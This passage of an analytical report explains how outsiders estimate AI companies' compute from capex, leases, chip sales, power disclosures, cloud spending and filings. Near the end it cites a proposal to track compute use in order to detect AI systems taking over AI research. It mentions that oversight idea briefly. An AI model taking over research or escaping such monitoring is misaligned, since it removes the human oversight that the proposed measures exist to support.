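A finance lease on the shell alone has a similar effect. Together, the landlord and the user report $57.8 billion of capex, equivalent to 1.41 GW, compared with exactly $41 billion under an operating lease. Wachter and Wachter leave two landlords, Applied Digital and Hut 8, out of their main figures because the answer depends on how each tenant classifies its lease.

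The dollar value of a rental contract is also only a rough indication of the campus's size. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running 1 GW of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A supplier that only covered its costs could therefore charge from $29 billion to $54 billion for five years' use of the same 833 MW.

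### Chips paid for and chips at work

A campus takes years to build and fill. Suppose the builder spends evenly on the shell over two years, then pays for the equipment in four equal quarterly batches, and each batch starts running three months after payment. The table compares the capacity in operation with estimates based on the user's capex to date.

| Time since construction began | Estimate if the user buys everything | Estimate if the user has an operating lease on the shell | Capacity at work |
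|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.17 GW | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 0.33 GW | 0 | 0 |
| 2½ years | 0.67 GW | 0.33 GW | 0.25 GW |
| 3 years | 1.00 GW | 0.67 GW | 0.75 GW |
| 3¼ years | 1.00 GW | 0.67 GW | 1.00 GW |

If the user buys everything, the estimate is too high until the last batch of equipment starts running. If the user leases the shell instead, the estimate leaves out the shell but still counts equipment before it runs. These two errors nearly cancel out while the campus fills up, and the estimate then stays a third too low.

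The delay between buying chips and using them varies. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave's delay fell from three months in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of the year, partly because idle chips are so expensive. Microsoft said in July 2026 that it had nearly halved the time needed to get newly delivered GPUs running in its largest regions. But a company can install chips only where it has space and power. According to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power for several years, but not really short of processors.

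Cash capex can also lag purchases. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose from $6.9 billion to $22.6 billion in the nine months to March 2026. Microsoft paid $80.1 billion for property and equipment over that period, so it acquired about 20% more than it paid for. An estimator who used only the cash figure would count the unpaid purchases several months after Microsoft received them.

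Multi-year contracts cause the largest timing errors. By June 2026, Microsoft's customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of future sales, but Microsoft expected to record only about 30% (roughly $203 billion) as revenue within a year. The total also includes software subscriptions, so even the $203 billion overstates what customers will spend on computing.

### Published industry totals

Wachter and Wachter put the 2025 capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $381 billion and forecast $755 billion for 2026. At $41 billion per gigawatt, those sums would pay for 9.3 GW and 18.4 GW, but both results need several corrections.

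The largest error comes from counting non-AI spending as AI spending, and is unrelated to financing. The five companies were already spending about $155 billion a year in 2022, much of it on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. If that spending continued unchanged, only $226 billion went to the AI boom in 2025, enough for 5.5 GW, and the 2026 figure would fall to 14.6 GW. The true amounts probably lie between these and the uncorrected figures, because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI.

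The totals also contain a timing error. For 2025, Wachter and Wachter use fiscal years that ended in June for Microsoft and in May for Oracle, but their 2026 forecasts cover roughly the calendar year, so the comparison spans 18 months for these two companies.

The paper's quarterly figures imply that Microsoft paid about $84 billion in calendar 2025, compared with the table's $65 billion. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, compared with the table's $21 billion. With these figures, the 2025 total rises to about $414 billion and forecast growth falls from 98% to 82%.

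Limiting the total to five companies omits other chip owners. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four neoclouds spent another $41 billion in 2025 and would spend about $95 billion in 2026. These amounts add 11% and 13% to the five-company totals for those years. The figures for the two private neoclouds, Crusoe and Lambda, come from press reports and are much less reliable than the rest.

Oracle's capex is also incomplete, because some customers supply their own chips and others pay in advance so that Oracle can buy them. Wachter and Wachter estimate that, at the peak, the equipment going into Oracle's data centers could be worth 1.3 to 2 times its reported capex. If that ratio applied to the whole 2026 forecast, $20 billion to $65 billion of equipment would be missing, or 3% to 9% of the five-company total. The upper figure is probably too high, because a company that buys chips with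 a customer's advance payment would normally still report the purchase as capex. Only the chips that customers supply are clearly missing.

Wachter and Wachter say that Microsoft's cash spending on property and equipment already includes finance leases, but Microsoft reports the two separately. A total based on cash payments therefore probably double-counts leased buildings less than their description suggests.

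Their 2027 estimate of $1.09 trillion rests on weaker evidence. They expect Microsoft's leases that have not yet commenced to become additions to property and equipment, but only finance leases do. They also value Amazon's commitment to supply OpenAI with 2 GW of Trainium capacity at $20 billion to $30 billion, using a cost of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. That cost per gigawatt matches Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for the shell and power alone. At his full cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, 2 GW would cost $82 billion, although Amazon's own chips are probably cheaper than the Nvidia equipment he assumes.

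Van Nieuwerburgh puts the same five companies' capex at more than $400 billion in 2025 and more than $800 billion in 2026, when he expects it to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. He estimates that the American buildout will require $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year.

Dividing $10.3 trillion by $41 billion per GW gives 251 GW. Van Nieuwerburgh expects only 183 GW to be complete by 2032, with another 118 GW to follow. At a constant cost per GW, the 183 GW would take $7.5 trillion, and most or all of the other $2.8 trillion would go to campuses still unfinished in 2032. Treating the full $10.3 trillion as spending on finished campuses would therefore overstate 2032 capacity by 37%.

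Other published totals combine suppliers with their customers. KBRA's $574 billion capex total includes Nvidia and Broadcom, but this causes little double counting because chips that a supplier makes for sale are inventory and don't enter its capex. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also account for around 89% of the total.

9fin counts $2.7 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, but that total can include some of the same hardware twice. If Microsoft orders chips from Nvidia and Nvidia orders the parts to make them, both orders can appear in the total.

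*The economics of the AI boom*, a personal research page by vikrambahure, raises one estimate of the 2026 buildout from $646 billion to about $786 billion by adding projects financed off hyperscalers' balance sheets. In principle, this is the right correction for a leased shell, because adding the landlord's $13.7 billion to the user's $27.3 billion gives the full cost of the campus. But it works only if the extra $140 billion is construction spending in 2026. If it includes loans that developers will draw over several years, the higher estimate counts some later spending as 2026 spending.

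### Where the errors cancel

If a total includes the capex of every company that owns chips or buildings, whatever an operating lease or cloud contract leaves out of one company's capex appears in another's. The main remaining gap is equipment held by private financing vehicles that publish no accounts, such as the one that leases TPUs to Anthropic.

Errors can also cancel by chance. Microsoft reported $41 billion of capex in the June 2026 quarter and said it had added a gigawatt of capacity, which exactly matches Van Nieuwerburgh's average. But the gigawatt covers data centers of all kinds, and some of the money went to ordinary servers and to sites that hadn't opened yet. The capex also excludes buildings that Microsoft uses on operating leases. The match suggests that the estimate is roughly the right size, but it doesn't show that each step is right.

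For a single company the errors usually remain, and they mislead most when the company changes how it obtains compute. Suppose a company builds 1 GW in one year and buys everything, for $41 billion. The next year it adds 1.5 GW, but uses operating leases for the shells and buys only the equipment. Its capex is again $41 billion, so the estimator sees no increase even though the company added 50% more capacity than the year before. If it adds another 1.5 GW in the third year and an SPV buys half the chips, its capex falls to $20.5 billion and its expansion appears to have halved.

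Once a company leases every new shell, the estimated growth rate is accurate again, but the estimated level stays a third too low. The growth error therefore lasts only while a company is switching to leases, as many are now.

The equipment share of capex can change substantially, as Microsoft's figures show. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft spent roughly half of its $34.9 billion capex in the September 2025 quarter, or about $17.5 billion, on processors. A year later, short-lived assets accounted for about $34 billion, or 75% of capex.

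An estimator who assumed a share of two thirds in both quarters would have overstated this spending by a third in 2025 and understated it by 11% in 2026. The estimate would have grown by 30% while the spending almost doubled.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The estimate for a company that leases the shell depends only on equipment's share of the campus cost, because the cost per gigawatt cancels out. The estimate is 0.60 GW if that share is 60% and 0.75 GW if the share is 75%. For a user that rents everything, the estimate is zero whatever the assumptions.

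Van Nieuwerburgh's two drafts give some idea of how uncertain equipment's share of the cost is. In March 2026 he estimated $5.6 billion of equipment for a 200 MW campus, assuming that AI hardware would use 70% of the power and cost $40 million per megawatt. In the September draft he keeps the $5.6 billion but writes that the campus can support 167 MW of computing equipment. At the March price, 167 MW of equipment would cost $6.7 billion. Equipment would then make up 72% of the campus's cost, which would total about $46 billion per gigawatt.

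Rising prices push every estimate up. If higher component prices added 10% to the cost of the equipment, the campus would cost $43.7 billion and the estimator would count 1.07 GW. This is already happening to some extent. Wachter and Wachter note that Meta raised its 2026 capex forecast by $10 billion partly because of component prices.

Mistaking total site power for IT power can cause more than twice the error of counting a finance lease as capex. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion is for 1 GW of total site power. For 1 GW of IT power, the cost would be about $49 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $44 billion. An estimator who took the $41 billion to mean IT power would overstate the computing equipment by 20%.

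Converting power to compute is even less certain. At Abilene's density, 833 MW of IT power would provide about 720,000 H100e. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 142 kilowatts per rack implies about 422,000 GB300 chips, or 1.07 million H100e if each GB300 counts the same as a GB200. His calculation leaves no power for equipment outside the racks. Subtracting Epoch AI's allowance for that equipment reduces the count to about 369,000 chips, or 930,000 H100e, which is still 30% more than at Abilene's density. That difference is almost as large as the error from leasing the shell, even though the estimator knows exactly how much power the campus has.

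## What chip sales, power data and other companies' filings can recover

When a special-purpose vehicle buys chips for Anthropic, the purchase doesn't add to Anthropic's capex. But the vendor still records a sale, the chips draw power, Anthropic pays rent, and lenders want to know what secures their loan. Outsiders can use all of these as evidence, though financing can distort each one.

| Evidence | What it measures | How financing can still mislead |
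|---|---|---|
| Chip vendors' revenue | Chips delivered to the first buyer | The first buyer may be a vehicle or neocloud acting for someone else |
| Disclosed power capacity | Equipment a company can run, whoever owns it | Totals may include sites not yet running, or omit machines a partner operates |
| Satellite images and permits | Buildings, cooling and power supply at one site | The tenant can change while the site looks the same |
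| Cloud bills | What a user pays for rented compute | Prices differ between contracts, and the supplier may own shares in the customer |
| Lenders' and landlords' documents | Megawatts, dates and rent for one project | Most describe plans, and many cover only the building |

### Chip sales

Financing hardly affects estimates of how many chips there are worldwide, because a vendor records a sale whether the buyer pays cash or borrows. It has a larger effect on estimates of who bought them.

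Epoch AI's *Methodology* partly relies on Nvidia's statements to divide the company's sales among buyers. For much of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-center revenue. For the quarter to January 2026, it said that "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over half. Epoch AI takes the first group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle, and the second to be the same four plus Meta. On that reading, the statements imply that the five companies' combined share fell, since the earlier figure excluded Meta. Epoch AI's individual estimates for the five companies in 2025 add up to nearly 60%, and it used 53% for the January quarter.

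Some of that fall could come from a change in financing. If a hyperscaler rents chips from a neocloud instead of buying them, the sale is counted under Nvidia's other customers, even though the hyperscaler uses the chips.

Epoch AI can't list all the owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, and neoclouds may hold most of that share. The first buyer is an especially poor guide to who ends up with these chips. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls, apparently mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies.

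Sales are also a poor guide to when chips start running. Many GB200 racks sat idle for months in early 2025 after cloud companies received them, because of overheating. Epoch AI points out that applying one typical delay to every chip can cause a further error. Suppose vendors have sold 21 million H100e in total, up from 7 million a year earlier. If two thirds of chips start running a year after sale and the rest start immediately, 11.7 million are running. Assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give 7 million, which is 40% too low. Separate financing for chips and buildings could make delays more uneven, since either can arrive late.

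### OpenAI's power and its cloud bill

OpenAI's disclosed power capacity grew from 0.2 GW in December 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW by December 2025. These totals cover the data centers it uses, whoever paid for them. Epoch AI converts them into compute as follows:

1. It adjusts the 1,900 MW for rounding, possible error and the chance that the figure includes cooling. The median result is 1,950 MW of IT power.
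2. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters.
3. It divides the power for each type of chip by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and network. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090.
4. It converts the chips to H100e and adds them up.

This gives 1.74 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.25 million and 2.19 million.

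The estimate is uncertain partly because OpenAI could mean gigawatts of IT power or of whole-site power, which also includes cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on IT power and 10% on whole-site power. The whole-site reading would give just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

The amount of compute a megawatt supports also depends on the age of the chips. At the wattages above, a megawatt runs about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to provide 1,210 H100e. The 1.3 GW that OpenAI added in 2025 would provide 0.9 million H100e if it all ran H100s and 1.6 million if it all ran GB200s.

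Epoch AI's second method starts from reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's bill reflects the average fleet over that year, so Epoch AI first estimates the annual rate of spending on December 31. It then divides that rate by the price of an H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year.

If spending grew smoothly, OpenAI was spending about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.5 billion a year at the end of 2025. At those rates, Epoch AI's median estimates imply prices of about $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour.

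| Date | Compute from power (90% interval) | Compute from cloud spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) |

The 2025 estimates from the power and spending methods differ by only 6%. This is good evidence for the result because the methods don't share price or wattage data. But the estimates' uncertainty intervals are much wider than that gap, so some of the agreement may be luck.

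For 2024, the spending estimate is 32% higher than the power estimate. The methods therefore disagree about growth in 2025, when compute rose 4.5-fold according to the power method and 3.2-fold according to the spending method. Old contracts could explain the gap. If spending followed a smooth curve, the 384,000 H100e in the power estimate would have cost about $3 an hour each. That was the typical price of a one-year H100 rental in 2023, before it fell to just over $2 in 2024. If OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices on much of its fleet, the power estimate is right and the spending method assumed too low a price. OpenAI's spending could also have grown more slowly in late 2024 than the smooth curve implies.

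Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for the relevant dates, whereas the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals.

Both methods probably omit the machines Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers, so their agreement is not evidence about that compute. OpenAI's leaked accounts also support the spending figure only loosely. The figures from Cape Fear Advisors imply that OpenAI paid Microsoft nearly $17 billion in 2025, about as much as OpenAI's whole reported cloud bill. OpenAI also rented from other companies, so either some of the money it paid Microsoft was for something other than cloud computing or the reported bill is too low.

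The spending method becomes less reliable when rental prices change. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $1.70 an hour, that would rent an average of 3.4 million H100e over the year. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026. A 30% increase would bring the rate to $2.21 an hour, and the same money would rent 2.6 million. The effect on OpenAI should be smaller, because long contracts protect part of its fleet from the increase.

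### Why Anthropic's bill and power disagree

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's total. Its estimated power capacity was 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's. The 1.4 GW estimate comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors.

OpenAI had an interest in how investors saw Anthropic, and outsiders don't know how it arrived at its figure for Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. If OpenAI wanted to impress investors with its lead, the memo would be more likely to understate Anthropic's capacity than to exaggerate it. An understatement would make the gap between power and spending even harder to explain.

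| Measure | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Cloud spending during 2025 | 42% |
| Rate of spending at the end of 2025, estimated below | about 50% |
| Compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's medians | 68% |
| Power at the end of 2025, from the memo | 74% |

Epoch AI suggests four explanations. The first is timing, because a company that expands late in the year has a large fleet in December but a small bill for the year. Anthropic's prospectus allows a partial test, since it shows compute and infrastructure expense of $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If that expense covers the same things as the reported bill, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, nearly twice as much. If spending grew steadily at that pace, it reached a rate of about $12 billion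 a year by December, half of OpenAI's. Timing therefore explains about a quarter of the gap between 42% and 74%.

Differences in power efficiency also explain a small part of why Anthropic's share of compute is lower than its share of power. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 977 for the rest of its fleet.

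Price could account for the rest. To rent 68% as much compute as OpenAI with half the spending, Anthropic would have to pay about 27% less per H100e-hour. That is plausible for a fleet made up largely of Trainium and TPU chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, although Google doesn't have to pass that saving on to customers.

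The fourth possibility is that the bill and the memo cover different things. For example, the memo might include machines that Amazon had installed but not yet charged for.

If Anthropic instead paid the same price as OpenAI, it could rent only about 860,000 H100e at its rate of spending. This is just within the 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million around Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million.

Evidence from Amazon's data centers supports a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. They would provide 470,000 H100e and draw more than 600 MW. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts each, they would need about 870 MW, or 62% of the memo's 1.4 GW, before counting any chips from Nvidia or Google. This supports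 the memo's figure but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic's statement came nearly four months after the date in the memo.

The growth rate of Anthropic's compute is less certain than the total. There is no power figure for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimates 209,000 H100e from spending. Comparing that with the power-based estimate of 1.19 million a year later gives 5.7-fold growth, but mixes two methods. Using the spending-based estimate of 860,000 for 2025 instead gives about fourfold growth.

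### Satellite images and permits

Satellite images and permits provide evidence about a data center regardless of how its owner financed it. The images show when a company finishes the building and installs the cooling equipment and substation. Permits for construction and backup generators can give planned sizes and dates, though the applicant is often a project company with an unfamiliar name.

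Satellite images are most useful for filling gaps between company statements. SpaceX reported that its Colossus sites had about 1.0 GW of capacity in March 2026 but gave no figure for the previous December. Epoch AI used a model based on satellite images to estimate that Colossus 2 had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January. It gave a one-in-three chance that part of the next batch was running at the end of 2025. That batch would provide the equivalent of 278,000 H100s, half as much as the rest of the two sites combined, so the year-end estimate depends heavily on when it started running.

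Identifying the user from above is harder. At least one industry analyst says Amazon's site in Mississippi, which has about 200,000 H100e, is for Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably the only user there but is less sure than it is about Indiana. The method also misses many smaller sites. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the large data centers it tracks hold only a minority of the world's AI compute.

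### CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave's compute is easier to estimate because the company does little besides rent out AI chips and has published both chip counts and power. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. The chips added in 2024 therefore used an average of 1,472 watts each. That is within about 1% of Epoch AI's separate estimate for Nvidia's H100 and H200, so CoreWeave's power figures almost certainly cover only IT power.

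CoreWeave reported its power capacity every quarter in 2025 but stopped giving chip counts. Capacity at the end of each quarter was 420, 470, 590 and 850 MW. Epoch AI divided each increase among chip models in line with Nvidia's recent sales mix, using 2,080 watts for each B200, the GPU in the GB200, and 2,258 watts for each newer B300. It estimated that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 GPUs, for a total of roughly 497,000. That total is equivalent to 781,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

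Epoch AI then added chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, which raised the total to 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI describes this inventory as 79,000 GPUs, but its totals imply only about 23,000 GPUs, so the 79,000 figure is probably in H100e.

Two checks support the estimate. Multiplying CoreWeave's 850 MW by the density at Abilene gives 734,000 H100e, 6% less than the estimate for installed chips. If customers rented 80% of the estimated fleet at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, it would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The revenue check is weaker because a different assumption about price or use could make a wrong fleet estimate match the actual revenue.

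The 90% interval for CoreWeave has a width of only 6% of the estimate, compared with 54% for OpenAI. It is probably too narrow, because it doesn't allow for the possibility that CoreWeave buys a different mix of chips than Nvidia's other customers do. But the method shows how much a few operating figures can add to financial accounts, and CoreWeave's heavy borrowing doesn't affect the result.

### Crediting chips to the company that controls them

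Once outsiders know how many chips exist, they still have to decide which company to credit with them. As described earlier, Epoch AI credits the company that controls the chips and counts rented chips as the cloud company's. The table applies this rule to four cases.

| Equipment | Legal owner | Company credited |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at Colossus 2 | Partly outside investors | SpaceX, through xAI |
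| Future servers at Hyperion | Probably Meta, in a building owned by the joint venture | Meta |
| OpenAI's chips at Abilene | Oracle | Oracle |
| TPU racks in AI XPV Platform | The vehicle | Probably Anthropic |

This rule keeps compute in the estimate when its financing changes. If Epoch AI had counted chips by legal ownership, it would have missed the ones investors bought for xAI, even though xAI used them just as it used its own.

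The rule is harder to apply when a financing vehicle and a cloud company do similar things. xAI and OpenAI both have multi-year contracts to use chips that someone else owns, but under the rule the chips xAI uses count as xAI's, while those OpenAI uses count as Oracle's. The difference is defensible because Oracle runs a cloud business, whereas a financing vehicle only holds the equipment and collects rent.

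A practical test for crediting chips to a company is whether it can move them to other work. Anthropic can do so with AI XPV Platform's racks for five years, so they should count as Anthropic's. SpaceX can give notice and take back the machines it rents to Anthropic, so those should count as SpaceX's. Epoch AI credited all TPUs to Google through 2025 and planned to review this once Broadcom sold them to other companies. For AI XPV Platform alone, the choice of rule will eventually determine which company is credited with more than 800,000 H100e.

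### What lenders and landlords reveal

Outside financing moves compute off the user's accounts, but it also creates documents about it. Lenders want to know a project's size, completion date and rent, and small landlords often have to tell their shareholders about a single large lease. A hyperscaler that builds with its own cash can keep these details private.

S&P's rating of the Hyperion debt gives the campus's capacity, and TeraWulf disclosed the megawatts, rent and lease term at Lake Mariner. Microsoft's accounts are much less detailed, giving $329.1 billion for leases that have not begun but no sites or megawatts.

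Rents in smaller deals can help estimate how much capacity Microsoft's lease total represents. Rent is about $1.5 million per megawatt per year at Hyperion and $1.8 million at Lake Mariner. If Microsoft pays similar rents for an average of 15 years, its leases would cover between 12.2 and 14.6 GW. The documents reduce the uncertainty about rent to about 20%, but they don't show how long Microsoft's leases run, which remains the larger uncertainty.

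A company's share prospectus can reveal a competitor's compute as well as the company's own. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage from SpaceX's prospectus in which SpaceX names Anthropic as a customer, gives the monthly price and says it is training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Anthropic had not yet published its own prospectus.

Epoch AI also used SpaceX's prospectus to estimate how much compute xAI rented from others. The prospectus doesn't give the amount, but two expense lines covering infrastructure and cloud computing rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025. Much of the increase was probably depreciation of xAI's own equipment. After allowing for that and for earlier spending, Epoch AI judged that xAI was paying $1 billion to $2 billion a year for cloud computing. At $2 an hour each, that would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e, so rented machines could make up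 only a small part of xAI's fleet.

A supplier's filing can also narrow down a customer's figures. Meta reported $30 billion of binding commitments for 2026, but that total combines cloud computing with other purchases. CoreWeave's disclosures about its major customers narrowed down Meta's cloud spending.

However, these documents cover projects that needed outside money, so an outsider who relies on them will see more of the compute that neoclouds and young developers use than of the compute that hyperscalers build with cash. Private vehicles publish no accounts, and much of what outsiders know about AI XPV Platform comes from Broadcom, which is publicly traded.

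The loan documents also describe future capacity better than current capacity. The five buildings that Google supports through Fluidstack will have 1.43 GW of IT power, about as much as the memo gave for Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025. An outsider who treated the loan documents as evidence of current capacity would have roughly doubled their estimate of Anthropic's compute.

Even a public filing can be hard to use if you rely on press reports about it. Forlini writes that Anthropic's $125.2 billion of chip rent excludes interest, but Reuters reported that interest is included. The rent would pay for about $125 billion of equipment if it excludes interest, or about $105 billion if it includes interest at 6% over five years.

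### Research or serving customers

None of this evidence shows what the chips are used for. A developer can train a model on a machine in the morning and use it to answer customers' questions in the afternoon, without any change in its owner, power supply or rent. The split between these uses matters for forecasts because research compute helps produce the next model, while serving customers brings in revenue.

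OpenAI is a partial exception. According to Epoch AI, reported spending suggests that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and used a larger share for research in 2024. An even split implies about 870,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025. The figure would be 610,000 if the research share were 35%, and 1.13 million if it were 65%. Uncertainty of that size about the split would affect the research estimate as much as all the uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's fleet.

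Outsiders can't tell from revenue what share of Anthropic's compute serves customers unless they also know its profit margin on each request. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini. Each dollar spent on compute for customers would have brought in $5.20 if they used 40% of the compute, or $2.60 if they used 80%. Anthropic also has software that distributes work among several kinds of chips and clouds, so knowing what one data center is used for may be a poor guide to how the company uses its compute overall.

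The most direct remedy is for developers to report the split. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how much computation goes to each stage of training, and to evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI and serving customers. The tracking is meant to detect AI systems taking over AI research, which might show up as a rise in internal use. The researchers expect companies to have most of the data already, because computing is expensive and large training runs need months of planning.

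Chan and colleagues also propose reporting compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion of its $19 billion research budget on compute in 2025, or about 42%. A rise in this percentage could mean AI was replacing researchers, but it could also come from larger training runs or higher chip prices. The percentage is less commercially sensitive than the full split but less useful for estimating compute, since an outsider would still need the size of the budget and the price per chip-hour.

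Companies have reasons not to disclose their compute use. In 2024, many leading developers stopped publishing how much compute they used to train each model, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. That would protect individual companies, but outsiders still couldn't compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Companies might also categorize the same work differently, and someone would have to check their figures.

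Other gaps need different disclosures:

| What outsiders can't see | What would show it |
|---|---|
| How much delivered equipment is running | IT power in operation at the end of each quarter, as CoreWeave reports |
| What future leases will provide | Megawatts, start year and length, with buildings separate from chips |
| Chips in private vehicles | The number and model of chips delivered so far, which lenders that pay in stages probably know |
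| Who uses a cloud company's chips | Capacity rented from others, resold to others and kept for internal use |
| How much compute runs models sold through a partner's cloud | A separate figure from the developer or the partner |

A rule issued in 2024 by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, could help with some of this. It will require listed companies to separate staff pay and depreciation from other costs within expense lines such as research. As issued, it applies to annual reports from 2027. For a developer that rents its chips, subtracting staff pay from research expense would give a tighter upper limit on what it spends on research compute, but the remainder could still combine cloud bills with data and other services.

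Stricter accounting for guarantees would help investors more than people who estimate compute. New Constructs, an investment research firm, calls residual value guarantees a loophole and warns clients about the one Meta gave for the Hyperion campus, but leaves it out of its own calculation of Meta's debt. Recording the guarantee could add as much as $28 billion to Meta's liabilities, but it would not help outsiders estimate how many chips the campus holds.
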